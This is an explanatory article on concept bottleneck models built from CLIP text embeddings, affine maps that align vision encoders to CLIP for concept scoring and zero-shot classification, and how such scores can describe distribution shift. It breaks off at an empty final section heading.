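# Concept bottleneck models built without concept labels, and explaining distribution shift in human concepts

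## What are concept bottlenecks, joint image-text embeddings and distribution shift?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores its input on a list of concepts a person can name, such as "striped" or "black wings", and then predicts a class from those scores alone. Most classify images. A user can see which scores a prediction is based on, and can change a score to see how the prediction responds. The original design needed people to mark every concept in every training image. Later designs take the concepts from text, with the help of networks trained on captioned images. The scores can also be used to describe in words how one collection of images differs from another.

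### The original bottleneck

Researchers were already recognising faces and animals through named attributes in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook those systems in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought the idea back in a form that works with modern networks. Their model runs in three steps, written here in the notation of Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*:

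1. A vision encoder g, a network that turns an image x into a list of numbers, computes the image's features: z = g(x).
2. A concept predictor h turns the features into k concept scores, one per concept: c = h(z).
3. A class predictor f, often just a weighted sum for each class, turns the scores into a class: ŷ = f(c).

To build one, Koh and colleagues took a standard network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a penalty for units that disagreed with the concept labels. A concept label is a person's note that a concept is present in or absent from a given image. It is separate from the class label, which names the species or the disease grade. They compared three ways of training. An "independent" bottleneck learns f from the true concept labels and learns to predict concepts separately. A "sequential" one learns to predict concepts and then fits f to those predictions.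 A "joint" one learns everything at once by minimising

class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ falls to zero, the joint model turns into an ordinary classifier.

On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and about 24% for the other two bottlenecks. It got individual concepts wrong about 3% of the time. This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because only about one concept label in ten was positive, so always answering "absent" would be wrong only roughly 10% of the time. On knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 compared with 0.441.

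Suppose a birdwatcher gives such a model a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo and the model predicts "yellow-billed cuckoo". With a linear f, the total for each species is a sum of concept scores times fixed weights, so the birdwatcher can list the terms. In this invented example, "yellow bill" scored 2 and has weight 1.5 for the yellow-billed species, which adds 3 to its total. "Black bill" scored −1 and has weight 1.5 for the black-billed species, which subtracts 1.5 from its total. The brown back, white belly and long tail count about equally for both birds, so the bill scores determined the prediction. The birdwatcher can see that the bill is black, sets "black bill" to 3 and "yellow bill" to −3, and reruns only the last step. The bill now adds 4.5 to the black-billed cuckoo's total and subtracts 4.5 from the yellow-billed cuckoo's, so the prediction changes to "black-billed cuckoo".

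Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. In their bird experiments, they set each corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. They corrected related concepts together, because a person who sees a black wing also knows that the wing isn't red. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they had to correct several groups of concepts to see a large gain, partly because they picked the groups at random. The corrections came from stored labels, which the experiment treated as always right, rather than from radiologists or birders. An intervention changes only a number inside the model. If swelling helps a model predict arthritis but doesn't cause it, correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction even though treating the swelling would not change the disease.

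One x-ray result shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge these models. With λ at 0.01, the joint model learned scores that matched their concepts less well, and replacing those scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Correcting a score helps only if it roughly measures the concept it is named after. One way this can fail is leakage, where the scores contain class information beyond what the named concepts express.

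### The price of concept labels

The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 11,788 photographs, each originally labeled for 312 yes-or-no attributes, or about 3.7 million labels in total. Each label came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were. They kept only the 112 attributes still present in at least ten species after the vote. The vote removed noise, but it also gave males, females and young birds of a species identical labels, even though they often look different.

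Radiologists labelled the x-rays, and for most concepts only one of them read each image. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 clinical features because they were too rare to learn. They name the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of the method, though one partly offset by needing less data. On the x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as the standard network trained on all of it. If a doctor is already looking at an image, adding a few concept labels may be easier than finding another patient.

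That situation is fairly unusual. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that most applications have no concept labels at all. Each added concept requires another pass through the images, which is still enough work to influence how recent methods are designed. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) treats labelling a full dataset as computationally infeasible and labels only 1,000 images per concept.

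### Concepts as directions

A cheaper route starts from the features themselves. A vision encoder may produce 2,048 numbers per image, and a person can make little of them one at a time. Taken together, though, they define a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and arrows can be compared. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 when u and v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have similarity 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so they have similarity 0.

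A concept vector is a direction in this space that represents a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found these directions using example pictures. To get one for "striped", they would collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run both sets through a trained network, and fit a linear classifier to separate their features. In some experiments, 30 photographs of the concept from a search engine were enough. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped side. The cosine similarity between that vector and a new image's features serves as a concept score.

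The vector captures whatever the examples have in common, which may be more than the person intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the three most similar were pinstripes. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, also tend to give overlapping directions. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, though a meaningless one. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refitted the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random photographs and tested whether small steps along it consistently affected the network's prediction of a class.

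Collecting thirty pictures per concept takes much less work than labeling every image, but the work has to be repeated for each new concept and becomes substantial when there are several hundred.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP uses a phrase in place of the example pictures. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). It has one encoder for images and one for text. Their outputs have the same number of entries, so they share one space, called a joint embedding.

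Training works on batches of N pairs. The encoders turn every image and every text into a vector, and the cosine similarity s between image i and text j fills one cell of an N × N grid. The N cells on the diagonal belong to true pairs. For image i, the loss is

−log [ exp(t · s_ii) / Σ_j exp(t · s_ij) ],

where t is a scale that the model also learns. This is small when the image's own caption scores well above all the others in the batch. A matching loss runs over the images for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, each step contrasts the true pairs with about a billion false ones. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, and found that asking only which text goes with which image was far more efficient.

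A joint image-text embedding can be used almost directly for zero-shot classification, which means choosing among classes given only by name, with no labelled examples. Each class name is put into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the resulting texts and the image are encoded. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The text encoder in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier.

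The wording of the text affects accuracy. Bare class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. The plain template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. Results also varied a lot by subject, and the 2021 models did poorly at counting objects, reading satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. On most datasets their zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples using features from the same encoder, with the encoder's weights kept fixed.

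The text can describe a concept instead of naming a class. For example, the similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of "a photo of something striped" gives a score for the concept "striped", without anyone having to collect labeled examples of stripes.

### What "without concept labels" leaves in place

A concept bottleneck model built "without concept labels" is trained without human judgments of which concepts are present in each image. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) describes a bottleneck with "no concept supervision" in this sense. The method computes similarities between images and text-derived concept vectors, then fits a linear layer that predicts the class labels from those similarities. Debole and colleagues describe the same final step across several designs. This step still requires class labels, such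 as which photographs show crows, and a person or a language model must write the list of concepts. Checking whether the concept scores are right also requires some concept labels. Moayeri and colleagues used a dataset that had them, but used those labels only for checking.

CLIP learns the link between the word "striped" and the look of stripes from its training captions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models of this type as "surrogate labeling functions", stand-ins for the human annotator. The supervision therefore comes from hundreds of millions of texts that accompanied other images, rather than from deliberate judgments about the images at hand. This leaves whoever builds the bottleneck with much less labeling work, but if CLIP has learned a concept poorly, the errors can pass straight into the scores.

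Researchers use inconsistent terms for this. Radford and colleagues noted that earlier papers had called similar ways of learning from captions unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Bottleneck research has the same problem. Alshami and colleagues class bottlenecks that get their concepts from CLIP or language models as unsupervised. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) instead counts those with concept labels from language models as supervised, and reserves "unsupervised" for models that learn unnamed concepts from class labels alone. "Annotation-free" is also unclear. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it for methods that need no concept annotations, and its own method draws on a pool of concepts that may come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as a few active units from a large learned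 dictionary.

### Distribution shift

A classifier learns from one collection of data and then meets another. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define distribution shift as the case where the two follow different probability distributions, p_train ≠ p_test. For an input x with label y, the joint distribution splits in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y),

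and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs p(x) change, while the relation p(y|x) between input and label stays fixed.
- **Label shift:** the class frequencies p(y) change, while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. A bird reserve with many more crows than the training set would be an example, if its crows looked the same.
- **Concept shift:** the relation p(y|x) itself changes, so that the same input should now get a different label.

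Koh and colleagues tested a severe case of covariate shift. They cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own type of scene, and then shuffled the scenes for the test. A robin might appear against the sky in training and on a grassy plain in the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%, which is better but still far from robust. They attribute the improvement to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, for example, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, and the model is less likely to associate them with any one background. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts or another kind of shift may not give the same result.

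The name "concept shift" is confusing here because "concept" refers to what a label means, not to attributes such as "striped" or "indoors". *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives as examples the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which get revised, and the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. Moayeri and colleagues report that scores for "indoors" differ sharply between ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test set photographed in people's homes. This is a change in the inputs, not concept shift, because "chair" means the same thing in both datasets.

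Concept scores depend only on the image, so comparing them across two collections can reveal a change in p(x), including one caused by label shift. The comparison cannot by itself reveal a change in p(y|x). For example, identical photographs of a soft drink from two states would get identical scores even if people in those states call the drink by different names.

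## How can text be compared with features from an encoder that never saw text?

A CLIP text vector lies in CLIP's own space, so its cosine similarity with features from another encoder is meaningless. Often the similarity is undefined because the vectors have different lengths. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, while the CLIP model ViT-B/16 produces 512. Even when the lengths match, the third number from one encoder has no particular relation to the third number from the other. To make the comparison possible, researchers either translate the encoder's features into CLIP's space or train a new text encoder to fit the features.

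### Translating features into CLIP's space

Moayeri and colleagues translate the features. Any photograph can go through both encoders, which gives two vectors for the same content. From many such pairs, a simple map can learn to predict one vector from the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the frozen encoder and through CLIP's image encoder. Image i gets features z_i from the frozen encoder and a vector v_i from CLIP.
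2. Find the matrix W and the vector b that minimise the average squared error, (1/N) Σ_i ‖Wᵀz_i + b − v_i‖². This is ordinary least-squares regression, and the fitted map is the aligner.
3. Put the name of the concept into several templates, encode each with CLIP's text encoder, and average the results into one text vector t.
4. For a new image with features z, compute Wᵀz + b. Its cosine similarity with t is the concept score.

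Fitting needs only images, without captions or class labels, and happens once per encoder. After that, adding a concept requires only a pass through the text encoder, which can process thousands of short phrases in seconds. Moayeri and colleagues used seven of CLIP's templates, such as "a bad photo of the {}" and "a {} in a video game". For a setting such as "in a tree", they also inserted every ImageNet class name, so t was an average of about 7,000 vectors and didn't depend on any one object. Using the word "object" instead of the class names gave similar results.

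Suppose both spaces have only two dimensions. In this invented example, b is zero, and W makes the first output equal to the second feature and the second output equal to half the first feature minus half the second. An image with features (2, 1) then maps to (1, 0.5). If the text vector for "striped" is (1, 0) and the one for "indoors" is (0, 1), the cosines are

1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89 and 0.5 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45,

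so the image scores higher for "striped". A second image has features (4, 1), which point in nearly the same direction as (2, 1). It maps to (1, 1.5), with cosines of 0.55 for "striped" and 0.83 for "indoors". Anyone who had skipped the map and compared (4, 1) directly with the text vectors would have got 0.97 and 0.24, which is the wrong way round.

Moayeri and colleagues fitted W and b by gradient descent, in about six passes through the images. They found it crucial to rescale the features first, because some encoders produce numbers that barely vary from image to image, and limited numerical precision then makes the fit worse. They scaled each encoder's features until the variance of the entries was 4.5. When they mapped three encoders into the space of a fourth, a random fifth of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 250,000, gave about the same accuracy as the full set. Images from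 about a third of the 1,000 classes were also enough, so the map also works for classes it wasn't fitted on.

### How much the map preserves

There are two measures of the fit, both computed on held-out images. The first is the coefficient of determination, R². For one entry of the target vector it is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the entry's mean).

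A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The second is retained accuracy. It uses the target model's own classifier, which normally works on the target model's own features. Feeding it translated features instead gives the aligned accuracy, and

retained accuracy = aligned accuracy / the classifier's accuracy on its own features.

For example, a classifier that gets 76% of images right on its own features and 70% on translated ones has a retained accuracy of 92%.

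Moayeri and colleagues computed both measures for pairs drawn from 27 encoders in six families. Two families were ResNets and two were vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. One family of each type was trained on class labels and the other on images alone. The fifth family was ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes to the image, and the sixth was CLIP. R² was above 0.6 for many pairs and highest between models with the same architecture or training method. Encoders from the other five families mapped well into CLIP, although CLIP had learned from captions and from different images. Features from transformers trained on class labels translated best into other models' spaces. Another model's classifier was sometimes more accurate on these translated features than on that model's own features.

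Mapping in the other direction, from CLIP into other encoders, retained less accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's smaller vectors. An affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, can't add dimensions. With 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs, every output lies on a flat 512-dimensional slice of the larger space, just as an affine map from one number into a plane can only draw a straight line. The map can't reproduce variation outside that slice. The same limit applies to moving the text vectors into the encoder's space instead of mapping the encoder's features into CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues report in *Text2Concept*, a shorter workshop version of the same work, that this was less effective.

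These measures are encouraging but fairly coarse. An R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation in CLIP's vectors unpredicted. Retained accuracy depends only on what distinguishes the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a map could lose almost all information about "striped" and still retain high accuracy if stripes matter for few of those classes.

### Why the map is affine

A deep network in place of W would fit better. However, it could also work out for itself things that the original encoder had left tangled up in its features, and the concept scores would then partly describe the new network. Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map so that translation would change the meaning of the features as little as possible. The algebra shows what this achieves. Before the division by lengths, the score is

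t · (Wᵀz + b) = (Wt) · z + t · b.

The term t · b is the same for every image. Wt is a direction in the encoder's feature space, so the aligner turns a phrase into a concept vector like the ones Kim and colleagues fitted to example photographs. If no direction in the features tracks the concept, W can't create one.

This guarantee is limited because W can greatly amplify a direction that hardly varies in the original features. A high-quality score for "striped" shows that a linear map can recover stripes from the features, but not that a classifier built on the same features uses that information.

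The same map can also turn vectors into words. Moayeri and colleagues moved the class weight vectors of three ImageNet classifiers into CLIP's space and had the language model GPT-2, guided by CLIP, produce one word for each. Human raters judged about 94% of the words relevant to pictures of the class, but only 67% named the main object. One model's vector for "water tower" produced "freeway", possibly because freeways often appear in the background of those photographs.

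### Training the aligner on class names

The aligner could instead learn directly from class labels. Its features still go through Wᵀz + b, but training now compares the result with the text vectors of all the class names. If s_k is the cosine similarity with the name of class k, the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

−log [ exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) ].

Moayeri and colleagues trained aligners both ways on ImageNet for two ResNets and two vision transformers, and compared their zero-shot accuracy on other tasks. The table gives the average advantage of regression in percentage points.

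| Tasks | All four encoders | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | −5.0 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| Unrelated to ImageNet | +11.2 | +14.7 | +7.7 |

The related tasks use ImageNet's classes, broader groupings of them, or similar objects in other images. The unrelated tasks cover hair colour, texture, plain colours, shapes and house numbers. Cross-entropy trains the aligner only to tell the ImageNet classes apart. A car is still a car whether it is red or blue, so this aligner can discard colour without increasing its loss. Regression has to reproduce everything that varies in CLIP's image vectors, including colour. It is usually the better choice for a concept bottleneck, because most useful concepts are not ImageNet classes and regression needs no class labels.

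According to Moayeri and colleagues, the transformers lost more on the related tasks because their feature vectors are shorter than CLIP's. This makes it hard to reproduce CLIP's vectors in full, whereas cross-entropy requires only separate clusters. Shorter vectors can't fully explain how well an encoder aligns, though, since transformers trained on class labels had the best retained accuracy.

A map fitted by regression depends on the images used to fit it. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, used ImageNet to fit a linear map from DINOv2, a strong encoder that Meta trained on images alone, to CLIP. The mapped encoder did slightly better than CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet but much worse on textures, satellite images and facial expressions. ImageNet may contain too few such images to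 fit the map, or DINOv2 may represent them differently from CLIP. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case an aligner fitted on everyday photographs needs checking on specialised images before anyone uses it on them.

### Training a text encoder to fit the images

An aligner inherits the errors of CLIP's text encoder. Locked-image tuning (Zhai et al., 2022) does not use CLIP's encoders. It freezes the vision encoder and trains a text encoder on captioned images with the same contrastive loss as CLIP, so only the captions' vectors change during training.

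Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, applied this recipe to DINOv2. The result was good at classification but worse at matching captions to photographs. It picked the right photograph for a caption 30.2% of the time on the COCO dataset, compared with 38.0% for a CLIP model that they trained from scratch. Their improved method, dino.txt, makes several changes:

- DINOv2 produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. dino.txt joins the summary vector to the average of the patch vectors, so the text also has to fit local details. This raised caption matching to 34.7%.
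- Two small trainable transformer blocks sit on top of the frozen encoder and adjust its output. Adding them raised the figure from 35.1% to 42.1%.
- A larger text encoder and a more balanced selection of training images brought it to 45.4%.

Training took 19 hours on 128 graphics processors, compared with 110 hours for a CLIP model that was less accurate on ImageNet. It was still large-scale training, with captioned images drawn from a pool of 2.3 billion.

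*DINOv3* (2025) describes the same recipe for DINOv2's successor, and this version is now a common starting point. For example, *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds on it to label every region of an image with words. The approach does best at region labelling because each patch has its own vector to compare with text. On ADE20K, a region-labelling benchmark, the DINOv3 version scored 24.7 out of 100, compared with 10.8 for SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type model. The DINOv3 version was slightly worse than SigLIP 2 at classifying whole images and much worse at finding the photograph that matches a caption (45.6% compared with 55.3%).

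Jose and colleagues tested their text encoder on text-only tasks and found it 4.2% worse than CLIP's on average. Without the two trainable vision blocks, it was another 3.2% worse. Freezing the vision encoder seems to be part of the reason, because the text encoder then has to match fixed image features that were learned without text. *TDDN* (2026) goes further and freezes an existing text encoder as well as DINOv3. It trains only the blocks that connect them, which have about 80 million parameters and take roughly 15 hours to train.

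dino.txt is less suited than the affine map to explaining an existing encoder, because it adds vision blocks that are small non-linear networks, and its concept scores describe the frozen encoder and these blocks together. The affine map also takes far fewer resources, since it needs only uncaptioned images and a copy of CLIP. dino.txt makes more sense when good scores, especially for parts of an image, matter more than the original features.

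### Do different models represent the world alike?

Moayeri and colleagues took the success of their linear maps as a sign that diverse models represent images in relatively similar ways. They also argued that vision models and language models learn much of the same information. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from images or text.

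The usual test uses n captioned images. For each image, a vision model finds the k most similar images, and a language model finds the k captions most similar to that image's caption. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbour agreement, is the fraction of the k images whose captions are also among the k captions, averaged over all n images. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with the usual k = 10 and n = 1,024.

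*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for DINOv2 and a language model at this size, which means that between one and two neighbours in ten matched. With 15 million candidates, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car, so both models will find it. In a large one, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

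Other measures can overstate similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some give unrelated networks higher scores just because their feature vectors are longer. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions to estimate the scores expected by chance, and corrected for them. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces largely disappeared, but the agreement on nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that with about 1,000 samples, those neighbours reflect only broad categories.

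Some evidence still supports convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share a semantic structure fine enough to reflect subtle human judgments. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found agreement above 0.3 with clean, detailed captions. With those captions, stronger language models also agreed better with DINOv3, whereas Koepke and colleagues had seen this trend level off with noisier captions. But Herbst and colleagues used the coarse setting, comparing ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so their result doesn't answer the objection about detail. They also found that separately trained models can agree more by this measure than CLIP's two encoders do. CLIP's text vectors are still useful for classifying images, so neighbour agreement is a poor guide to whether text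 can score a concept.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides perhaps the most striking evidence that text and image networks share a structure. For each word in a language model, Murphy and Brostow computed the internal direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each class in image classifiers trained without any text. They then fitted a single rotation between the two sets of directions, using fewer than 600 class names, and tested it on 120 other classes. Adding a word's rotated direction inside an image classifier raised the score of the matching class above almost all others. Mapping from classifier to language model also worked. These results are hard to explain unless the two kinds of network arrange objects in a similar way. However, the test covered only names of objects, and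 a bottleneck also needs attributes such as "striped".

The aligner relies on a much weaker claim than the full hypothesis. CLIP already links images to words, so the map only has to connect one vision encoder to another, and the evidence for that kind of match is considerably better. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour agreement of up to 0.54 between vision models. In the tests by Koepke and colleagues, pairs of models of the same kind, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with millions of candidates.

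Some of this similarity may come from shared design or shared data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models are more alike than trained ones by a common measure (0.864 compared with 0.612), which suggests that architecture alone accounts for much of the similarity. Architecture can't explain all of the similarity in the experiments by Moayeri and colleagues, who mapped between ResNets and transformers. Shared data is a more serious concern there, because every encoder outside the CLIP family had learned from ImageNet, which also supplied the images for fitting and testing the maps.

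Some vision encoders are also easier to align with text than others. Jose and colleagues applied plain locked-image tuning to two frozen transformers of the same size. With DINOv2, the resulting system classified 78.8% of ImageNet images correctly from class names alone. With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, the figure was 52.3%.

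## How well does an aligned encoder recognise classes it knows only by name?

Once an aligner maps an encoder's features into CLIP's space, the encoder can classify images zero-shot as CLIP does, using one text vector per class name. Its accuracy is a rough check on the concept vectors, since a vector that points the wrong way will match the wrong images. Moayeri and colleagues ran this check on 14 datasets in 2023.

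### The 2023 tests

The aligned encoders had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet, some with its class labels and others with just its images. The comparison model was CLIP ViT-B/16, whose text encoder also supplied the class vectors. CLIP is about three times as large as each aligned encoder, and its training set was roughly 300 times the size of ImageNet, so Moayeri and colleagues treated it more as an upper bound than as a competing model. Every model used the same untuned prompts.

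Five of the datasets regroup ImageNet's classes into broader ones. On a task with 17 kinds of animal, such as salamander, turtle and lizard, vision transformers trained without labels got 85% right, compared with about 6% for guessing. Four more datasets have images that look unlike ImageNet's, including tiny pixelated photographs, black-and-white pictures of clothes, and portraits sorted by hair colour. The aligned encoders also did well on these, and beat CLIP in a few cases. Most of the classes, such as airplanes and T-shirts, had counterparts in ImageNet, so these four datasets differed from it more in how the images look than in the concepts they show.

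The remaining tests used simpler concepts. The encoders did far better than chance on textures, such as "banded" and "blotchy", and on diagrams of five shapes. On house numbers and handwritten digits, however, most models barely beat the 10% expected from guessing. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which also struggled.

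Most of the aligned encoders beat CLIP at naming colours, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be less sensitive to colour. The evidence for this is thin. Their colour dataset had eleven images, one plain patch for each of eleven colours, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by nine percentage points. If a model named eight correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 43% to 90%, even if the patches were a random sample of coloured images. They are not, because each colour appears in one shade with nothing else in the picture. The test also used only one prompt ("a swatch of the color {}"). A different shade of brown or a different prompt could change the ranking.

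Naming the colour of a plain patch is a different task from noticing that a car is red. When Moayeri and colleagues used an aligned ResNet-50 to score 28 attributes in ordinary photographs, the colour scores seemed the least reliable. This doesn't show how CLIP would do on the same photographs, but it gives little reason to trust an aligned encoder's colour scores.

### What the scores reveal about the encoder

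Moayeri and colleagues conclude that "models learn far more than what they are taught". Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. The encoders never received text, or labels for the test classes.
2. Their weights stayed fixed, and the aligner is only an affine map, which can't add information about an image.
3. The aligned features still matched the right class names far more often than chance.
4. So the encoders had already arranged images by these concepts, in such a way that a linear boundary can roughly separate them.

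They also deny that this is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, because they never change the encoder.

The claim about labels is strongest for the self-supervised encoders. An encoder trained on ImageNet's labels had already learned to separate the finer classes that make up "salamander" and "turtle", so the aligner only had to group them. It could do this because it was also fitted on ImageNet, and CLIP places different salamanders near each other and near the word "salamander".

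Although the aligner can't add information, it can learn a lot itself. For ResNet-50 it has about a million weights, which Moayeri and colleagues fitted to CLIP's vectors for more than a million images, with 512 numbers per image. Each vector works as a soft label, so the aligner is much like a linear probe trained on CLIP's outputs instead of human labels. Even when such a probe scores well, the concept may have played little part in how the encoder arranged its images.

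A vision encoder can gain zero-shot ability by learning to imitate CLIP-type image vectors. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to reproduce the features of several larger models, including the image features of PE-Core, one of the strongest image-text models of 2025. They connected the encoder to PE-Core's text encoder only after training. It then classified 83.3% of ImageNet images correctly from class names, compared with 85.2% for the PE-Core model it had imitated. The gap was larger on four shifted versions of ImageNet, at 81.1% compared with 86.2%. Because Huang and colleagues changed all of their encoder's weights, their result doesn't show how much zero-shot ability an affine map alone could provide.

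Work on "stitching", which joins the front of one network to the back of another through a small trainable layer, gives another reason for caution. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that even random noise can pass this kind of test. They gave each ImageNet class its own random vector, scattered noise around it, and fed the results into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier. The joined system reached 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs. They also joined a network that had seen only plain colours to one trained on grey digits, and the joined system sorted the colours perfectly. They think this works largely because the inputs form tidy clusters, which the connecting layer can match to any classes.

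Their connecting layer learned from class labels, whereas the 2023 aligner had to meet the stricter requirement of reproducing CLIP's vector for each image. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that layers trained on the task can produce features outside the range the receiving network normally produces, and examines matching features directly as an alternative. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also calls similarity measured this way misleading, and argues for checking compatibility in both directions.

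Direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem for the coarse ImageNet tasks. An encoder could give every image a random code for its ImageNet class and nothing else. With 2,048 features, an affine map could send each of the 1,000 codes to the average CLIP vector of its class. The mapped codes would separate salamanders from turtles quite well, even though the original codes for two salamander species would be no more alike than those for a salamander and a truck. A label-trained encoder could therefore pass these tests without having arranged its classes into broader groups. The self-supervised transformers had no labels to build such codes from, so their 85% is more informative. The texture and shape tests are also harder to explain this way, since the random-code encoder would have no codes for textures or shapes.

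Some evidence does favour the encoders. Moayeri and colleagues used the same fitting procedure for every encoder, so the procedure alone can't explain why one ResNet read handwritten digits twice as well as the others. Similarly, when Jose and colleagues trained text encoders for DINOv2 and MAE, two frozen transformers of the same size, DINOv2 did far better. Differences between encoders are therefore more trustworthy than any single encoder's accuracy.

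Three controls would help to separate the encoder's share from the aligner's:

- **An untrained encoder.** Someone would fit an aligner to the same architecture with random weights. Whatever accuracy it reached would come from the architecture, the pixels and the imitation of CLIP, and only the excess over that would count as something the encoder had learned. Moayeri and colleagues tested only trained encoders. The control matters most for colour, because the colour of a plain patch is already in its pixel values and could easily survive a random network.
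- **A different alignment set.** If accuracy changes when the aligner's data change and the encoder does not, part of the score belongs to the aligner. This does happen. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) describes aligning a frozen encoder, BEiT-B/16, to text using captioned photographs. Adding the weight vectors of a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger ImageNet collection, improved zero-shot accuracy with every alignment method tested. In *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026), an alignment fitted on one captioned collection kept about three quarters of its retrieval score on another (59.7% compared with 79.3%).
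- **Concepts missing from the alignment set.** The aligner's images would include no salamanders, say, and the test would then be on salamanders. The nearest existing result is that images from a third of ImageNet's classes were enough to fit a good map for all of them. That supports Moayeri and colleagues, but the target there was another image encoder instead of CLIP, and with hundreds of classes left, most missing ones probably still had close relatives in the set.

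Without these controls, the 2023 results show only that a linear map fitted with CLIP's help can find many concepts in the features. That makes concept scores worth trying, but it doesn't show that the encoder had organised its features around those concepts.

### Good features and good names

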